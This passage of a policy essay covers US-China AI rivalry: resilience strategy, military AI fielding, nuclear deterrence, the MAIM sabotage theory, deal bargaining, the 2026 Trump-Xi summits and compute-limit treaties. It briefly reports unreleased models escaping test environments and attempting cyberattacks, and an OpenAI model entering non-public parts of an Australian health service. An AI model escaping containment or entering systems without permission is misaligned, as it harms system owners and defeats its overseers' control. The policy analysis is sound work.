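Governments have mostly responded with bans and data rules. Several, including Australia's and Taiwan's, have barred DeepSeek from official devices. This is sensible for an app that sends information to servers in China, but a model running on local machines with no outside connection poses a different risk. Data rules should depend on where the information goes, and procurement rules should depend on what the system can do. A ministry might allow a vetted Chinese model to summarise public documents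 but forbid its use in weapons, intelligence or the control of essential services. Procurement rules should also require suppliers to disclose which model their product is based on, since a product with a Western name may be an adapted version of Qwen.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Some researchers want resilience to replace most efforts to stop dangerous AI from spreading. Toner's case for resilience depends on the falling cost of reaching any given ability. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also favors resilience, but on other grounds. It argues that restricting AI to a few trusted companies is hard to enforce and makes society more fragile, because everyone then depends on those companies and one leak can defeat the policy. It adds that a model often lacks the information to distinguish good uses from bad.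 A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters and bank checks are better places to stop the fraud.

The opposing view is that no defence can keep up with some attacks. An attacker needs only one route that the defender has failed to close, and pathogens spread faster than factories can produce vaccines. People who hold this view can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about email fraud and still want to delay public access to a model that could help design a pandemic for as long as possible.

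Differences in how long defences take to build explain much of this disagreement. If a defence takes 12 months to build and work starts only when a five-month adaptation buffer begins, people are exposed for seven months. Controls that delay attackers by three months cut the exposure to four months, as does finishing the defence three months sooner. Further delay doesn't help once the defence will be ready in time, but every month of delay is useful if nobody knows how to build one.

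For ordinary software flaws, this favours spending most of any extra money on repairs, because the repairs are known and many take less than seven months. For engineered pandemics, it favours both restricting the most dangerous abilities and building stockpiles. Encryption falls in between, because its replacement exists but will take years to install. Chip controls are a blunt way to gain this time, because they don't stop a developer that has already trained a model from publishing it. Giving defenders early access fits both views, because it restricts a model for a while so that they can prepare.

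Restrictions can also weaken defence. Mosk warns that limiting Mythos Preview to a few American firms left software in other countries less secure. Much of that software runs in allied hospitals and factories, so a policy that withholds a model from attackers should include a way for the people defending those sites to use it.

### Judging preparedness

A government can publish a resilience strategy without making anybody safer, so it needs to measure results. The warning signs in this table are illustrative.

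| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Time to fix 95 per cent of critical systems when attackers are using a flaw | More than 14 days |
| Time to restore essential services from backups, measured in a rehearsal | Longer than staff can work without computers |
| Problems from the last exercise that remain after six months | More than a fifth |
| Time to move essential work to another AI model | More than a day |
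| Vulnerable encryption that an organisation has located and scheduled for replacement | Less than all of it by the end of 2027 |

Average patch times don't show the longest delays, which are the most dangerous. If an organisation fixes 900 of its 1,000 machines in two days and the other 100 in three months, its median patch time is two days, but an attacker has three months to find an unpatched machine. Reports of patch times should also include the number of outages that fixes caused, or managers will improve one by making the other worse.

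Exercises are most useful when they begin after the attack has succeeded. In the story about the Pentagon's war game, the generals left at that point. A hospital should have to spend a day treating patients without its computers while its engineers rebuild a system from backups. It should repeat the exercise each year with a newer attacking model, because a team that could stop the 2026 model may not be able to stop the 2027 one.

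Funding shows whether anyone can act on the results. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation, and governments could publish the equivalent figure for AI. Otto quotes a security executive who expects replacing encryption to be hardest for organisations short of money and staff, including critical infrastructure. Giving each of the about 6,000 hospitals in the United States $1 million for repairs and rehearsals would cost $6 billion, less than half of what the CHIPS Act had paid chip companies by April.

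## Deterring and bargaining with a rival that has caught up

Governments can deter a rival state from using AI against them by making its AI less useful for that purpose, just as a hospital that can rebuild its systems from backups gives an attacker less reason to attack it. They can also bargain with the rival over limits on AI. Both approaches matter more at parity, when two countries' AI is roughly equal for the purpose in question. China has probably already reached parity for many military tasks, since a model six months behind the frontier can sort drone footage or plan a supply convoy nearly as well as the newest one.

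### Fielding AI quickly

Armed forces fight with the models they have put into service, which are older than the ones in their country's laboratories. A fielded model trails the world frontier by the country's capability lag plus the time its forces take to adopt a model. Suppose American models are at the frontier but the Pentagon takes 24 months to field one, while Chinese models are six months behind and China's forces take 12 months. American forces would then be using models 24 months behind the frontier, and Chinese forces models 18 months behind. Cutting the Pentagon's delay by a year would help more than doubling the American lead.

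Militaries have lost to rivals that had worse equipment but used it better. In May 1940 France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany, and many were better armed. But nearly all German tanks had radios, and German commanders had practised using tanks in large groups with air support.

Dan Hendrycks (head of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) make a similar distinction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call designing a military drone a "tame" problem, meaning one with a clear test of success. Reorganising forces to use AI and keeping people in meaningful control of it are "wicked" problems, which officials have to keep working on.

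The Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, drone video and other data to help American officers choose targets, shows what reorganisation can achieve. CSET found in 2024 that about 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps could use it to do work that had taken roughly 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps reached that point through years of exercises in which engineers worked alongside soldiers and changed the software as they went.

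The Pentagon can field office software faster than weapons. In December 2025 it began giving its roughly three million staff access to commercial AI models, and in January 2026 it set a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. But Replicator, a 2023 programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, had reportedly delivered only hundreds by its deadline.

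Reuters reported in 2025 that the Chinese state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's models to drive itself on support missions. Prototypes are weak evidence of what ordinary units can use. CSET's review of Chinese military journals found experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own.

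Several things slow the military adoption of AI in any country. Secret networks need their own hardware and security approval, older weapons store data in incompatible formats, and budget officials start planning about two years before the money arrives. Testing also takes time, and skipping it can be dangerous. Suppose software searches for missile launchers among 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. If it recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 2 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers, it flags 95 launchers and 198 other vehicles, so about two-thirds of its proposed targets are wrong. An officer with an hour to check all 293 would have about 12 seconds for each.

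A force that expects to face similar tools should assume the enemy can quickly find anything that transmits or stays still. It should spread out its headquarters, use decoys and practise fighting after its own AI has failed. It also needs more ammunition. If software finds 100 targets a day instead of ten and each takes two missiles, a stock of 2,000 missiles lasts ten days instead of 100. American units can also train against Chinese models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download.

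### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons limit what either country could gain from better military AI (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND and University of Pennsylvania, 2025). He thinks that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people across most tasks, would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike or block every missile. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep them off computer networks.

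A simple calculation supports Fearon's argument. If a rival has 300 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying them all is about 74 per cent. The calculation would not hold if one attack on the command system could disable all the launchers.

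Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident that deterrence would survive. They suggest AI might reveal hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defences work. Nobody has shown that it can, but Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. If they think a rival is about to gain such an ability, they may attack first even if they are wrong.

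### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues built a theory of deterrence on that fear. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state races towards superintelligence, it may lose control of its AI, which endangers everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Its rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A state that expected sabotage would not start the project. Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers.

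"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects two alternatives to deterrence. It argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would ban and no state could check that the others had stopped. It also argues that a government crash programme to build superintelligence first would provoke sabotage rather than outrun it, because the programme would be easy to see from space.

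MAIM is harder to operate than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, but under MAIM a state must act against an unfinished project whose purpose may be unclear. The threat works only if a state can detect the project, the right state is blamed for any sabotage, the sabotage makes a real difference, and both sides keep the conflict from spreading.

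Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are serving customers or training a dangerous model. The decisive step might also be a new algorithm, which doesn't need a new building that satellites could spot. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can spy on AI companies fairly easily and can demand inspections under threat of sabotage. They suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a site and report only whether it complies, without revealing its secrets. Each government would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspecting AI.

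Poor information is especially dangerous when the stakes are high. Let p be the chance that a project is a bid for dominance, D the harm if it succeeds and C the cost of sabotaging it, including retaliation. Sabotage appears worthwhile when

p > C/D

If D is 1,000 and C is 50, a government would act on a 5 per cent chance, and at that level of suspicion it would be wrong 19 times out of 20.

Sabotage can be hard to attribute because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. Developers who don't recognize sabotage will try again. If they blame sabotage for an accident, their government may retaliate against an innocent country. Mueller warns that hidden attacks weaken any deterrence based on punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues want every side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. That would make the general threat clear, but it wouldn't identify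 who caused a particular failure.

**Ability to disrupt.** Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can't protect a giant AI project. Building its data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. The argument is convincing for a single site, but a country can spread its computing across many, and copies of models and knowledge of methods survive the loss of a building. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the largest American site probably holds less than a tenth of the country's AI compute. If American compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the country would replace the lost compute in about six weeks. A saboteur might therefore have to attack repeatedly, and each attack could start a wider conflict.

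**Control of escalation.** Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes and broader hostilities. They want governments to agree on the steps in advance and to build data centres far from cities. But a company's data centres may both train models and serve hospitals and banks, so an attack that one side sees as limited could look to the other like an attack on its population.

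If each of the four conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only 41 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that MAIM needs careful maintenance, and they don't intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope that fear of sabotage will push states towards inspections. The theory is more useful as a warning about how a rush for superintelligence could lead to war than as a strategy to rely on. American companies also keep building larger sites above ground, so they evidently don't expect a rival to disable them.

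### Why a rival might refuse second place

A deal to slow AI can set the same limit for the United States and China or freeze each where it is. If both agreed not to train anything stronger than today's best American model, China could catch up in perhaps five months, though it would still have far less compute for running its models. Under a freeze, China would stay behind for as long as the deal lasted. It would also be more exposed if the deal broke down, because the United States, with seven times the compute, could then advance much faster.

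Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that Washington be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that slows both sides. It could throttle Chinese AI by restricting chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing power, or by cutting wider trade.

Suppose an unrestricted race is worth 50 to China, a race in which Washington throttles it is worth 20, and a deal with equal limits is worth 45. China would refuse the deal if Washington made no threat. If China believes Washington will respond to a refusal by throttling it with probability q, refusing is worth 50 − 30q, so it should accept if q is above one-sixth. The table changes these assumptions one at a time.

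| Situation | Value of accepting | Value of refusing and being throttled | Chance of throttling needed for China to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits | 45 | 20 | More than 17 per cent |
| Deal keeps China second | 25 | 20 | More than 83 per cent |
| Public ultimatum makes accepting humiliating | 30 | 20 | More than 67 per cent |
| China thinks Washington may throttle it even if it accepts | 27.5 | 20 | More than 75 per cent |
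| China has good chips of its own | 45 | 46 | No threat is enough |

The threat works best when the offer is fair, Washington makes it privately and China believes that accepting will bring relief. A threat can also make China reject a deal it would otherwise accept. If the deal were worth 55 to China, it would accept without a threat. But if a public ultimatum lowered that value to 40, China would refuse unless it thought throttling was fairly likely.

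China can also respond to threats by making more of its own chips over time. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators expected tighter American controls and thought they would backfire. Some believed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, so even an offer to negotiate can look like weakness.

Washington's best chance to use the threat is probably in the next two years, before Chinese chips improve. Its November rule on rented computing power applied some of the pressure, but Washington did not publicly offer to lift it in return for China pacing its AI development. Although the rule makes the threat more believable, China has little reason to think a deal would end the pressure without such an offer.

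### Slowing down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down. Salib and Goldstein note that the leaders of OpenAI and xAI made similar calls. These followed incidents in which unreleased models escaped from test environments and attempted cyberattacks. But according to Rhodium Group, Anthropic thinks Washington can risk a slowdown only if China slows down too.

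The condition follows from the size of the lead. Suppose America is five months ahead and halves its pace of progress. If China continues at full speed, it catches up in ten months. If export controls hold China to three-quarters of its normal pace, it needs 20 months. If both countries halve their pace, the same gap in ability lasts ten months instead of five, which doubles the time everyone has to prepare.

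The argument probably understates how much America could slow down on its own. Slower American progress would leave Chinese developers less to copy, so China would probably slow down too.

Researchers disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when neither side knows what the other can do, and that a faster and more open race might shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and countries neglect safety. Recent escapes from test environments support Brundage's view. Kreps's concern is a good reason for a pacing deal to include information exchanges, because slowing down in secret would prolong the uncertainty.

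### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met three times between January and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks as the first of their kind under Trump.

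Before the September summit in Washington, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a broad deal to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the worst risks. Both predictions were largely right. Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, hold another round of AI talks in November and sign a memorandum on military crisis communications (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

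After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is broader than the agreement President Biden reached with Xi in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean very little, since even an officer with 12 seconds to check each target is involved.

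US and Chinese leaders agreed at a summit on minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump warned at the summit that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

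Nothing in these accounts suggests that either country agreed to slow its AI development. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

The incident channel could be useful, but the governments have not said who will staff it, what they must report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In June 2026 an OpenAI model in an internal training exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's system, Beijing would have had to guess whether it was an accident or an attack. A useful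 rule would require each government to warn the other within 24 hours whenever a model enters systems in the other's country without permission.

Someone also has to judge which incidents are serious. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow up, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". It adds that changes of administration make continuity harder for the United States.

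Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI at home as well as at summits. In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems. A national safety framework revised that September includes the danger of people losing control of AI. These statements are better evidence of concern than speeches to foreigners, because they set priorities for Chinese officials and companies. They don't show that Beijing would accept limits on its own laboratories, and Chinese companies are still publishing powerful models.

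### What would make a later deal impossible

Governments that don't want a deal now may want one later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could remove that option. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of dangerous AI. He imagines an agreement that bans training above a set amount of compute, gathers most AI chips into monitored data centres, tracks new chips and restricts research that would make the ban easier to evade.

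Some ways of losing this option are much harder to undo than others.

| How hard it is to undo | Examples from Barnett |
|---|---|
| Reversible | States refuse inspections; companies block restrictions; someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of chips; chip production spreads to more places; developers learn to train across many small sites |
| Almost impossible | Methods become much more efficient; someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

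Better training methods weaken a compute limit even if everyone obeys it. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, and inspectors don't monitor clusters smaller than 1,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, a cluster of about that size performs 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, roughly one-eightieth of what the model needs. If training efficiency triples each year, an unmonitored cluster could train the model in a year-long run after about four years of progress. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, that point would arrive in less than two years. This is why Barnett wants to restrict some research, although inspectors would find research harder to check than the location of chips. AI that can do AI research would make checking harder still, because tracking human researchers would no longer be enough.

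Training a dangerous model is harder to reverse than building a data centre. Barnett points out that a finished model can run on only a few chips, so inspectors would have to watch far more places once it existed. Developers could promise to delete it, but training leaves copies on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove that all of them are gone. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite their distrust. But copies of a model are easy to hide, unlike missiles, which inspectors could count and watch workers destroy.

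Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI, because civilian and military systems look so similar that inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example through separate hardware or verifiable watermarks, and rewards companies that comply. This might help limit particular weapons, but it wouldn't stop a civilian laboratory from training a dangerous model.

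If neither side trusts software to monitor chips, both could disconnect their chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. Barnett calls this a last resort because it would also end the economic benefits of existing models.

### Measures that help in a race but hurt a deal

Some policies that improve a country's position now would make a later agreement harder to reach or check.

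| Measure | Help in a race | Effect on a later deal |
|---|---|---|
| Spread computing across hidden sites | Makes it harder to attack | Inspectors may never find it all |
| Automate AI research | Could lengthen the lead | Limits on human researchers stop working |
| Publish stronger open-weight models | Wins users abroad | Nobody can recall the models |
| Sell chips directly to many small foreign buyers | Spreads American technology | Governments lose track of the chips |
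| Cut China off from foreign chips | Slows China now | China may build a supply chain that outsiders can't monitor |

Protecting AI facilities could also provoke an attack under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Mueller lists hardening and hiding facilities among the ways to avert an attack, but Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. Dispersing computing facilities would make them safer in a war, but it may convince a rival to attack before they are dispersed.

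Export controls can help or hurt a future deal. Barnett supports controls on chipmaking machines because inspectors could monitor a few factories more easily than many. The controls preserve that advantage if they slow Chinese chipmaking, but could eventually destroy it if Triolo is right that they drive China to build its own industry faster.

Other measures help in a race and also keep a deal possible. Tamper-resistant location checks on chips make smuggling harder now and would help inspectors later. Renting chips to foreign customers through a few large cloud companies leaves the hardware where officials can find it. Protecting model weights stops a rival from stealing them and limits the number of copies a deal would have to cover. The two governments could also start telling each other where their largest data centres are, as Barnett suggests, since satellites can already see most of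 them.

If a measure does conflict with a deal, officials should count the lost option against it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that leaders will want a deal within three years, and that the deal would then be worth 50 units. A measure that makes the deal impossible loses 10 units on average, so it has to gain more than 10 in the race. The loss is smaller if the government can reverse the measure. It could open a secret data centre to inspectors after a few months of negotiation, but it could never withdraw a model that thousands of people had downloaded.
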